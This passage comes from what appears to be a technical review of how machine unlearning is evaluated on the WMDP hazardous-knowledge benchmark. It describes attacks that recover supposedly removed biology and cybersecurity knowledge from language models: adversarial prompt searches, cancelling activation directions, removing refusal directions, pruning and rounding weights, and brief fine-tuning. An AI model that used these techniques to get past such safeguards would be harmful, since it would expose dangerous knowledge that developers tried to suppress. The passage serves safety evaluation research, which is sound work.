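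RMU's result may reflect a broad loss of ability rather than the robust erasure that Diamant and colleagues see in it. Its model also fell from 100% to 26% on harmless boundary questions, and its MMLU score dropped by a third. If a model can no longer handle any biology questions, every attack on its hazardous biology knowledge will fail, whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights.

The paper's own figures strongly suggest that several of these models were no longer responding to the content of the questions. A further experiment put solved example questions before the boundary questions. The original models scored 99% or 100%. After RMU, NPO, SimNPO or OrthoGrad, the models scored exactly 25% in 14 of 16 runs and 26% in the other two. Random guessing gives exactly 25 correct answers out of 100 only about one time in eleven, while a model that always picks the same letter gets 25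 every time if the answer key is balanced. The same pattern appears on the hazardous questions, where Llama-3-8B models treated with RMU or SimNPO scored exactly 24.67% in five of six such runs.

Diamant and colleagues count these runs as failures to recover knowledge, but if the models were repeating one letter, the runs don't show what the models know. The same doubt applies to their conclusion that models are relatively safe from attackers without the weights. Both message-only attacks on SimNPO's Llama-3-8B model again scored 24.67%. They may have failed because the knowledge was inaccessible, or because a long and unusual prompt made the model repeat one letter. Publishing how often each model chose each letter would show which explanation is right.

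RMU on Zephyr-7B is a fairer test of the method, because Diamant and colleagues used the weights that Li and colleagues had released, and that model's general ability is intact. Its MMLU score fell by one point, and even its scores on high-school and college biology fell by only three. The strongest attack raised the WMDP score from 31.7% to 36.4%, so RMU did resist the attacks here. But the boundary score, which covers harmless biology questions close to the hazardous topics, dropped from 98% to 47%.

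Across the whole table, no method got close to chance on WMDP while keeping its neighbours. In all five cases where the plain WMDP score was below 28%, the boundary score was 38% or lower. The best boundary score, SimNPO's 67% on Zephyr-7B, went with a WMDP score of 45.6%, so that model had not forgotten much in the first place. (Its score under the "strongest attack" is lower than its plain score, because the measure takes the highest result among the attacks and leaves the plain questions out. An evaluator should include them.)

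Results with ELM show that harmless nearby knowledge that seems lost may also only be hidden. On Zephyr-7B, ELM's boundary score rose from 28% to 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. The hazardous score also rose, from 26.6% to between 40% and 56% depending on the examples. Solved examples can teach a model what kind of reply to give, but a handful can't teach it the answers to so many questions, so ELM had suppressed both kinds of knowledge without removing them. ELM is also the one method that failed against message-only attacks, one of which reached 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for GCG. That failure and Jang and colleagues' result make ELM a poor choice even for a company that keeps its weights private.

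For SimNPO and OrthoGrad, only GCG produced large recoveries on Llama-3-8B, and it needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients. A developer about to release a model openly should treat those recoveries as decisive. They matter less for a closed service, but they still matter because GCG can find strings that work on several models, as Diamant and colleagues note.

The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret because the original models scored only 44.4% and 41.8% on WMDP, which left less knowledge to remove. The strongest attack never raised an unlearned model above 42%. RMU on Llama-3-8B stayed at 26.6% throughout, but its MMLU score had fallen from 60.1% to 23.0%, so the model was broken and its resistance is not evidence of successful unlearning. NPO on Llama-3-8B kept 77% on the boundary questions, the best result in either subject, but still scored 36.2% on the hazardous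 ones.

### How far to trust the boundary questions

This argument depends heavily on the boundary scores, which come from questions written by a language model. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions in each subject into 25 categories and then write four safe questions for each category, giving 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions for relevance, correctness and safety. For biology, they used three language models as judges, including GPT-5.2 itself, because a proper check would have taken too much of highly specialised experts' time.

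They argue that the success in cybersecurity shows the procedure works. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check is missing for biology, the subject where telling safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge takes the most expertise. If some of the biology questions touch on knowledge that should be removed, part of the drop reflects successful unlearning. Errors in the answer key are a smaller concern, because the answers of two fairly small models matched it on 98 and 100 questions out of 100, which would be unlikely if much of the key were wrong.

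Zephyr-7B correctly answered 66% of WMDP's biology questions, 52% of MMLU's virology questions and 98% of the boundary questions, which GPT-5.2 was asked to write at doctoral level. The boundary questions may be much easier than intended, or the right option may stand out from the others, as it often does in WMDP. If the right option does stand out, part of what RMU damaged may be the model's ability to spot such options. Testing the model on the boundary questions' answer options without the question stems would show how much of the 98% depends on biology.

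With 100 questions, sampling error is large. RMU's 47% on Zephyr-7B could reflect a true score from about 37% to 57%, and the three-point gap between RMU and SimNPO on Llama-3-8B is well within that error. Diamant and colleagues say the set is big enough to detect a serious loss, and it is for a fall from 100% to 26%. But it's too small to rank methods that differ by ten points or less, and four questions per category are too few to show which topics suffered.

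### Harmless questions beside hazardous text

An unlearned model can also fail a harmless question because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RA²* by changing the context of harmless questions. In one test they inserted a piece of forget-related content into an ordinary MMLU question. In another they placed a whole WMDP question before an MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. In their example, an RMU model that had just correctly named chlorophyll replied with fragments when the user mentioned biosecurity while asking about plant pigments.

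After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 56.5% on MMLU, but 29.5% when a WMDP question came before each MMLU question. The original model scored 55.9% with the WMDP questions added, so the extra text has little effect on a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. The hazardous text made the RMU model fail MMLU questions that it answered correctly when they stood alone. This is direct evidence that RMU can produce near-chance scores without removing knowledge, and the model's failures on WMDP itself could have the same cause.

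Ling and colleagues blame the destination. Ordinary text never reaches RMU's random target, so later layers can't work with what arrives from there. Their method, Retain-Anchored Attraction (RA²), sends the activations on hazardous text to places that ordinary text does reach. First a program runs retain texts through the model and keeps 5,000 widely spread sets of activations as anchors. Then, for each token of a forget text with activations *u* at the chosen layer, it finds the three nearest anchors and trains the model to reduce

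$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}\alpha_j(u)\,\bigl(1-\cos(u,r_j)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *r<sub>j</sub>* is an anchor, α<sub>j</sub> is a weight that is larger for closer anchors, and cos measures how closely two sets of activations align in direction, with 1 meaning they point the same way. In a Velmora article, the activations for the word "festival" might move towards those that the retain texts produce for "market". A second loss, one layer up, preserves how the model processes retain texts.

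The table compares RA² with RMU, using averages over ten runs, in percent.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
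| RA² | 31.0 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

RA² forgets about as much as RMU on Zephyr-7B, and its score drops roughly half as much when a WMDP question comes first. To check that pushing activations toward the anchors was responsible, Ling and colleagues pushed them away instead and left the rest of the method unchanged. The WMDP biology and MMLU scores stayed almost the same, at 29.5% and 57.1%, but the score after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. A developer who checked only the two standard scores would have had no reason to prefer either version.

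The improvement is partial, since Qwen3-8B still loses 22 points with RA² when a WMDP question comes first. These tests also use general MMLU questions, most of them far from biology, so they don't show whether RA² preserves introductory virology or the specialist knowledge in the boundary questions. RA²'s loss also doesn't reward removing anything from the weights. Like RMU's loss, it redirects activations, but to somewhere less disruptive. That helps honest users but, like ELM's fluent answers, it may give an evaluator fewer outward signs that the knowledge is still there.

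## Looking for the knowledge inside the model

A model that fails every reworded question may still hold the answers. Someone with the weights can look for those answers directly, by reading the activations while the model processes a question or by changing something inside the model and asking again.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read an answer from a model's activations. The researcher runs the WMDP questions through the model, saves the activations each layer produces (usually at the last token of the prompt), and splits the questions into two halves. For each layer, a program uses the first half to find a list of weights for each answer letter. The probe then answers the second half by choosing the letter with the highest score:

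$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\left(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}+b_k\right)$$

Here **h**<sup>(ℓ)</sup> stands for the activations at layer ℓ, **w**<sub>k</sub> for the probe's weights for letter k, and b<sub>k</sub> for a constant. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers, and a question about Velmora produces (2, 1). If the weights are (1, −1) for A and (0.5, 2) for B, and the constants are zero, A scores 1 and B scores 3, so the probe picks B.

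Only the probe's accuracy on the second half of the questions, which it wasn't trained on, is evidence of knowledge in the activations. A layer of Zephyr-7B produces 4,096 activations per token, so a probe that chooses among four answers has more than 16,000 weights to fit to the first half, about 640 biology questions. With that many weights, it can fit those questions perfectly even if the activations contain nothing useful.

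Li and colleagues trained probes of this kind on RMU models, using half of the biology and cybersecurity questions for training and half for testing, and reported results for every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance in both subjects and at every model size tested. The researchers inferred that RMU changes the model enough to prevent it from recalling the information, rather than merely hiding that information.

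A score slightly better than chance may be no better than guessing. With about 640 test questions, guessing scores between 21.6% and 28.4% about 95% of the time. Picking the best of many layers raises the score that luck can produce. If Zephyr-7B's 32 layers were independent, the best would typically score about 28.5% by luck. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, avoids this problem by choosing the layer on separate development questions.

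### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and a model may encode an answer in a form that no weighted sum can detect. Suppose two activations have the same sign when the answer is "March", whether both are positive or both negative, and opposite signs when it is "June". Their product is always positive for March and negative for June, but no linear probe can separate the two months in every case.

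With RMU in particular, a probe could fail at every layer even though RMU left all the weights after layer 7 unchanged. RMU scrambles the activations at layer 7. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a different reading method, described below, and found that the right answers become readable at layer 19 in the original Zephyr-7B. A probe on the layers before layer 7 is therefore probably reading activations from before the model has computed the answer, and a probe on the later layers reads only what the model computed from scrambled input.

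Jang and colleagues trained probes on the original Zephyr-7B and its unlearned versions, and found a case in which a failed probe was misleading. In the ELM model, the knowledge became readable when they put the successful filler text before the questions. The weights were the same with and without the filler, so the activations on one prompt can't establish what the weights contain. Like Li and colleagues, they could read nothing meaningful after RMU. This shows only that their prompts did not get past RMU's scrambling, though they took it as a sign of more robust removal.

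### Controls for a probe

A successful probe can mislead too, because it may have learned the task from its own training. The right option in a WMDP question is often the longest, and a model's activations may well reflect the length of each option. A probe trained on half of the questions could learn to pick long options, and then score well on the other half without detecting any knowledge of biology in the model. The two halves may also overlap. If a question about Velmora's festival is in the training half and a reworded version is in the test half, the probe may have learned the answer "March" during training.

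Several controls help to separate these cases:

- Run the same probe on the original model. If it can't read the answers there, its failure on the unlearned model means nothing. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a probe meant to predict when a model would give in to pressure was barely better than guessing on the original models, so the researchers declined to use it to judge the unlearned ones.
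- Run it on a never-trained control. If the probe scores as well there, it isn't reading forgotten knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) made this kind of comparison for image classifiers, with both the original and a retrained model as yardsticks. Several methods that had reduced a class of images to zero accuracy still left that class easy for a linear probe to recognise.
- Train a probe on the answer options without the questions. Whatever it scores is the part that needs no knowledge of the answer to the question.
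- Shuffle the right answers and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The result shows how high luck alone can take the score.
- Train the probe on other material. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used sequences built from artificial rules, fitted its probe only on rules the model was meant to keep, and tested it on deleted ones. The probe could not have learned the deleted rules during its own training.

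For Velmora, the last control would mean training a probe on festivals in other towns and testing it on this one. A high score would be strong evidence that the model still encodes the month, but a low score would be ambiguous because the model might encode Velmora's month differently from the others.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested this on a small model, Pythia-70M, that had memorised seven passages. At one layer, the researchers removed the direction in the activations that their probe relied on. The probe's signal at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages, and the probability of each word fell by at most about 11%. The model evidently reproduced the text through some other mechanism.

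### Probes that write an answer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, object that a four-way probe is too limited a test, because unlearning can make it fail just by disturbing the ranking of four letters at one position. They trained a probe at each layer to write out the answer in words, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing.

Their theoretical argument concerns the last step of a model, which turns activations into a score for every token and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model computes two activations, *a* and *b*, and scores "March" as *a* + *b* and "April" as −*a* + *b*. Changing *b* raises or lowers both scores equally, so the output never reveals it, yet *b* could still encode the name of Velmora's mayor. More generally, they prove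 that

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side is the information the next token Z gives about a secret S once the preceding text C is known. On the right, ε measures how unevenly moving the activations in some direction changes the scores, and μ<sub>S</sub> is the average position of the activations in that direction for each value of the secret. If ε is zero, none of the information in that direction reaches the next token, however much the activations contain. The theorem proves that information can be hidden in a model this way, but not that any particular unlearning method hides it.

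On MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles and books, the researchers asked for the year of a celebrity's party, which was 2005. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but probes at layer 28 recovered 2005 from both. This example is weak evidence, since there are few plausible years to choose from, but the probes also recovered substantial amounts of the news articles from models that barely reproduced them.

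Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the answer options from WMDP's biology questions and had a language model grade how much hazardous knowledge each written answer contained. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But these probes recovered substantially more from RMU's activations than from those of SimNPO or NPO. RMU's success against linear probes was therefore partly due to the weakness of those probes.

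These stronger probes are also more likely to learn the task themselves. Each one starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output step, which has about 131 million weights in Zephyr-7B, and trains on roughly 1,000 answers. It could learn which terms are common in WMDP answers and get partial credit for using them. To measure how much this adds to the score, an evaluator would have to train the same probe on a control model that was never trained.

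### Reading a layer without training anything

The logit lens avoids that objection because it involves no training. It takes the activations from a middle layer and passes them straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. If the activations after layer 20 already favour "March", the output step will give "March" a high probability.

Applying the model's own output step to earlier layers requires no trained probe, so a high score can't come from a probe that learned the subject itself. A low score is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the output step was trained on activations from the last layer and may be unable to read earlier ones.

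Łucki and colleagues applied the logit lens to Zephyr-7B after every layer. The best layer of the original model scored 66.2% on the biology questions. After RMU the best layer scored 31.8%, and after NPO 38.6%. They also tested a model trained only to refuse, and its best layer scored 48.2% in their results table, though their text gives 56%. On this test, unlearning looked more thorough than refusal training. RMU's advantage disappeared in their later tests, which change the model.

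### Changing the model without teaching it

A tester who adds information to a model can't tell whether a right answer comes from the model or from the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that some evaluations introduce substantial new information. To avoid this, Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if someone can recover a significant part of the score without changing the weights, or by changing them with data that has little or nothing to do with the forgotten subject.

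They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and they trained the second with NPO plus a retain loss. They trained the third to refuse questions on the WMDP subjects, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers and from which NPO is derived. Refusal training is a known form of suppression, so the third model's results show what suppression looks like under each test.

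The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, in percent. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Text found by a search program, placed before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Cancelling certain directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
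| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The top row weakens the case for relying on WMDP scores. A model trained only to refuse scored lower on the ordinary questions than either unlearned model, even though the test compares the probabilities of the four letters and does not count refusals. Its score fell because the training used the correct options as rejected answers, which directly lowered their probability. The training also reduced the model's general knowledge, with MMLU falling from 58.1% to 49.7%.

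Cancelling directions means finding a pattern that unlearning has added to the activations and subtracting it while the model runs. The correction is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers to hundreds of different questions. The corrected RMU model scored 64.7%, which is indistinguishable from the original model's score. Applying the correction only in the layers RMU had changed was enough, which confirms that the unchanged layers still held the knowledge.

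Łucki and colleagues usually worked out the correction by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which an attacker may not have. When they used only the unlearned model, RMU's score still rose to 54.6%. The higher score they got using the original is the relevant one for judging removal, although whether an attacker has the original matters for judging the risk of a release.

Deleting weights is even less likely to teach a model anything. Łucki and colleagues identified between 0.9% and 2.4% of each model's weights as responsible for suppressing the answers and set those weights to zero. The RMU model's score rose by 24 points, so the remaining weights must have held the knowledge of biology.

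Fine-tuning changes what a model has learned, but this result is persuasive because it took so little data. Ten examples from general biology, chosen to exclude the hazardous papers, raised RMU's score by almost 32 points, or about 400 more correct answers, none of which were in the examples. MMLU changed by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully, though that is enough text to teach them some biology.

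### How far the comparison with refusal training holds

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training", since both of them obscure knowledge and fail the same kinds of test. The evidence is very strong for RMU on this model, because RMU did worse than refusal training on every test that altered the model or searched for a prompt.

NPO is harder to judge. No test that left its weights unchanged raised its score above 50%, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning". The recovery may also not all have been hazardous knowledge. The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored 41% on the same questions, partly by using cues in the options. An intervention that only repaired NPO's ability to read and compare options might also raise its score into the forties. Fine-tuning NPO on four-choice questions, as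 was done, could repair that ability too. Running the tests on the 868 questions in WMDP-Bio Robust would help settle this. RMU's scores above 60% are much too high for cues alone to be a likely explanation.

The cybersecurity results point the same way but are less clear, because the original model scored only 42.6%. The RMU model's score rose from 27.7% to 41.8% when weights were deleted and to 41.7% after brief fine-tuning. Cancelling directions in the NPO model broke it, reducing its cybersecurity score to 23.4% and its MMLU score to 25.6%. Without the MMLU score, an evaluator might have mistaken the low cybersecurity score for a sign that the knowledge resisted recovery.

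A recovered score also overstates what an attacker would get from the model. The text that restored most of the RMU model's score did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. When it did, the model's written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The model still had the knowledge needed to choose among four options, but it wasn't yet a reliable source of that knowledge.

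### The noise in an RMU model

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal study that took a few days, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) had already examined what RMU adds to the activations. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version on hazardous prompts. Just after the layer that RMU trains, the RMU version's activations diverged sharply from the original's and became much larger. They describe RMU as flooding the model with "junk" whenever a hazardous subject comes up.

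They estimated the direction of the junk and prevented the model from writing to it. The model stopped producing gibberish and recovered about 71% of its lost biology score and 45% of its lost cybersecurity score. They concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the junk, and a deeper part that remains once the junk is gone. They suspected that RMU had repurposed some components that used to help with these subjects, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

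Much of the "deeper part" seems to have reflected a limit of the test. Łucki and colleagues worked on the same model but allowed a different direction at each layer, and they recovered all of the lost biology score and about 93% of the lost cybersecurity score. A better intervention may recover knowledge that another misses, so an evaluator shouldn't report unrecovered knowledge as removed.

Replying to the post, one WMDP author said their work had focused on attackers who use a company's fine-tuning service. The author also wondered whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method, and thought "circuit breaking" might fit better. That term refers to methods that interrupt a model as it starts to produce harmful output.

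The junk explains how RMU can resist reworded prompts, as it did in Jang and colleagues' tests, and still fail here. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as acting like a switch. Once the early layers detect a hazardous term, they distort the activations for every token that follows. Suppose RMU has trained a model to do this for Velmora. A question about the festival will normally mention the town or something closely tied to it, whether the question is in Portuguese, in a letter or after a paragraph about gardening. Each version triggers the junk, so the later layers don't receive a usable question. If an evaluator cancels the junk, the later layers can process the question as they did before unlearning.

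Customers of a closed service can't cancel activations, so this failure matters less to the company that runs one. But they could type in a text that someone with access to the weights had found. The text that Łucki and colleagues found raised RMU's score from 29.9% to 53.9%, although the search program had optimised it on only six questions. Łucki and colleagues warn that noise can make the standard search program, which Li and colleagues had used, fail even if the knowledge is still in the model.

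### Removing refusal

If unlearning resembles refusal training, the ordinary refusal mechanism might be blocking knowledge that an unlearned model still has. In a short training project in 2026, one researcher tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier work had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The researcher looked for that direction in each model, cancelled it, and ran the WMDP biology questions again.

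The test worked cleanly on only one model, which had been unlearned with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. Cancelling the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, measured on requests not used to find the direction. Its WMDP score didn't rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. The controls, a direction built in the same way from other material and several random directions, had no effect either. For each of the other five models, either the researcher found no clean refusal direction or the model was too damaged to measure.

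The same researcher then repeated Arditi and Chughtai's intervention. The original Llama model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

| Biology score | RMU | ILU-RMU | NPO | IDK-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 28.0% | 34.3% | 26.6% | 34.9% |
| After the intervention | 53.9% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 42.1% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 57% | 61% | 64% | 19% |

MMLU scores stayed flat, and the matched and random directions again produced no significant recovery. The ILU-RMU model therefore still held much of the knowledge, and refusal was not what hid it. Łucki and colleagues' comparison with safety training holds for how easily the knowledge comes back. The mechanism that hides it can differ, though, so an evaluator who removes refusal and sees no change has ruled out only one way of hiding knowledge.

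This is a small, informal project on one base model, and some of its numbers are hard to interpret. The NPO model wrote incoherent text in response to any prompt, so its 56.4% may not reflect usable knowledge. The researcher also read a small sample of the answers that changed after the intervention. The reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40% of these answers for the RMU model and 47% for the ILU-RMU model. Among answers that were correct both before and after the intervention, the figures were 63% and 60%, so some of the incoherence came from the models rather than the intervention.

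### Rounding the weights

Quantization, or rounding the weights, also changes a model without teaching it anything. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why it can undo unlearning. A program divides the range of the weights into equal steps of size Δ and moves each weight *w* to the nearest one:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w-w_{\min}}{\Delta}\right)+w_{\min},\qquad \Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

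*N* is the number of bits the program keeps for each weight. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.52 to 0.51. With 4 bits, the step size Δ is 0.125, and both values round to 0.5, which erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008, and the values round to 0.523 and 0.508, so they remain different. If unlearning has moved most weights by much less than one step, rounding the unlearned model gives something close to a rounded copy of the original.

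*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that several existing unlearning methods had apparently removed. In its opening example, a model that had apparently forgotten the material retained about 89% of it after rounding. The main experiments used MUSE, which tests unlearning of news articles and books, so they give no figure for WMDP. The finding may not carry over to RMU, which changes only three layers and may move their weights too far for rounding to reverse.

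An evaluator can check this by rounding the weights of the original and unlearned models in the same way, then running WMDP and MMLU on both. If the unlearned model's WMDP score rises towards that of the rounded original, the knowledge was still in the weights. If it stays low, the changes were probably too large for rounding to erase. This doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because a method that only suppresses knowledge could also make changes that large.

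## Retraining briefly to see what returns

In a relearning test, an evaluator briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of its lost score returns. Łucki and colleagues nearly restored an RMU model's score by fine-tuning it on just ten harmless biology texts. Larger tests undo most of the unlearning methods researchers have tried them on, but their results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew.

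### The recovery fraction

The evaluator scores the original and unlearned models on the same questions, fine-tunes the unlearned one within a budget set in advance, and scores it again. The budget limits the number of training examples and the number of steps, each step being one update of the weights. The recovery fraction, R, is the share of the lost score that retraining restores:

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{relearned}}-s_{\text{unlearned}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

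For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues measured 63.7% on biology before RMU and 31.2% after it. Suppose a relearning test raised the score to 58% (an invented figure). Then

$$R=\frac{58-31.2}{63.7-31.2}=\frac{26.8}{32.5}\approx 0.82$$

and the retraining has restored about 82% of what RMU took away. R can go above 1 if the retrained model does better than the original, or below 0 if the retraining damages the model.

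R is less precise than the scores it comes from. With 1,273 biology questions, and treating the three scores as independent, the standard error of this R is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true value could be anywhere from 71% to 93%. On cybersecurity, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by only 15.8 points, and an R of similar size would have a standard error of about 9 points. If a method barely lowers the score, R depends on a handful of questions and isn't worth reporting.

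### Revealed or taught

Li and colleagues ran the first relearning test on WMDP. They unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral-7B, because they had found Zephyr-7B hard to fine-tune on plain text after its training as an assistant. Then they fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until its error stopped falling, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. (They discuss this as a result about RMU, but the experiment used the first release of the benchmark and the method that came with it, CUT.)

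The forget set contains the material the model was supposed to lose, and the retraining had no fixed limit. The result therefore shows a risk for open-weight models, but it doesn't show whether the model had retained the material or learned it again.

If very little retraining brings the knowledge back, it is less plausible that the retraining taught it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods for unlearning WMDP's biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. They attacked every version with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering with the activations or weights. Three of the six were forms of fine-tuning.

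Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU + LAT trains an RMU model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and RepNoise adds noise to the activations on harmful text. Representation rerouting (RR) is a form of circuit breaking, and PB&J projects activations. For each method, the table shows the version that best combined a low WMDP score with preserved general ability. Scores are percentages, and R compares the first column with the result under the strongest tampering attack.

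| Method | WMDP biology | After strongest prompt attack | After strongest tampering | R | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93% | 52 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 59 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84% | 60 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% | 59 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102% | 59 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 61 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19% | 54 |
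| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85% | 63 |

Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The attacks recovered more than 30 points of the WMDP score for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. RR and ELM had looked best before the attacks, but the attacks reversed nearly all of their effect. TAR mostly resisted the attacks, but its model was barely fluent, with an MT-Bench grade of about 1 out of 10, compared with nearly 8 for the original model. Che and colleagues therefore consider its resistance unremarkable.

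On the full set of biology questions, a 25-point gain is more than 300 extra right answers. One update from 64 passages can't plausibly teach a model that many facts, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. The exact value of R is less certain, because the passages came from biology papers, some of them in WMDP's forget set, and nobody measured how much the same passages would help a model that had never learned the subject. The original model gained only one point from the strongest tampering attack, but it can't serve as that comparison because it already had the knowledge.

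On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as the UK AI Security Institute's own unpublished prompt attacks on 60 of the models. A company could therefore use a relearning test as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, even if it keeps its weights private and no customer can fine-tune the model. But all 65 models came from the same base model, so the pattern may be different for others.

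### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger give a more direct answer to the objection that fine-tuning may teach the model the missing knowledge. They start with independent facts, meaning that none can be worked out from the others. They divide these at random into a set T for retraining and a set V for testing, and unlearn both. Then they retrain the model on T and test it only on V. They call this Retraining on T, or RTT.

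Suppose a model has unlearned 100 unrelated facts about Velmora. A tester retrains it on 80 of them, such as the mayor's name and the length of the bridge, and asks about the other 20, which include the month of the festival. None of the 80 facts implies that the festival is in March. If the model answers "March" and also gets most of the other 19 right, its weights must still have held the answers.

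RTT works because developers usually apply one unlearning procedure to all the facts, and this may train the model into one general behavior, such as producing noise whenever Velmora comes up. Retraining on 80 of the 100 facts can undo that behavior for the other 20 as well.

Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the weights after the original training, and U is the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Velmora held its festival in April, the training texts would have said so and the original weights would have been slightly different. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had learned "March" or "April". Accuracy on V gives an estimate of how much of this information remains. High accuracy shows that the information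 is still there, while accuracy near chance means that there is probably little left.

They used four datasets, each with five parts of 157 questions. Four parts, or 628 questions, made up T, and the fifth was V.

| Dataset | Contents | Why one fact shouldn't reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Separate events, split at random |
| MMLU | General test questions | T and V come from different groups of subjects |
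| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions | A filter removed questions that overlap |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Only chance connects a name to a year |

WMDP needed the most cleaning, because it contains duplicates and groups of questions that test the same skill. The researchers removed those groups by keyword, used a program to discard questions that resembled one another, and read the most similar remaining pairs themselves. The program filtered so strictly that most of the questions it discarded probably weren't duplicates.

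They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested gradient difference, RMU, and Random Incorrect Answer (RIA). RIA trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option, such as "The Velmora festival takes place in June". They unlearned facts using plain sentences but retrained and tested the models with multiple-choice questions, since a method should remove a fact in every format. For the main results, they used only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain questions.

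The model had learned the facts in Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped during its original training. On these datasets, retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's level for all three methods. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released.

The 88% is a plain ratio of two accuracies and will usually be higher than R. Suppose the original model scores 60% and retraining raises the unlearned model from 25% to 53%. The ratio is 88%, but R is 80%. If retraining had brought back nothing and the model were still guessing at 25%, the ratio would be 42%. One advantage of the ratio is that the original model goes through the same retraining before the comparison, which partly allows for gains from practice with the question format.

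Deeb and Roger also tried unlearning that was too strong to preserve the model's other knowledge. With RMU on the Years dataset, they reduced accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, which is chance level, and retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten dates. In this experiment, then, the facts did not survive just because the unlearning was kept weak to protect other knowledge.

### When the facts came from fine-tuning

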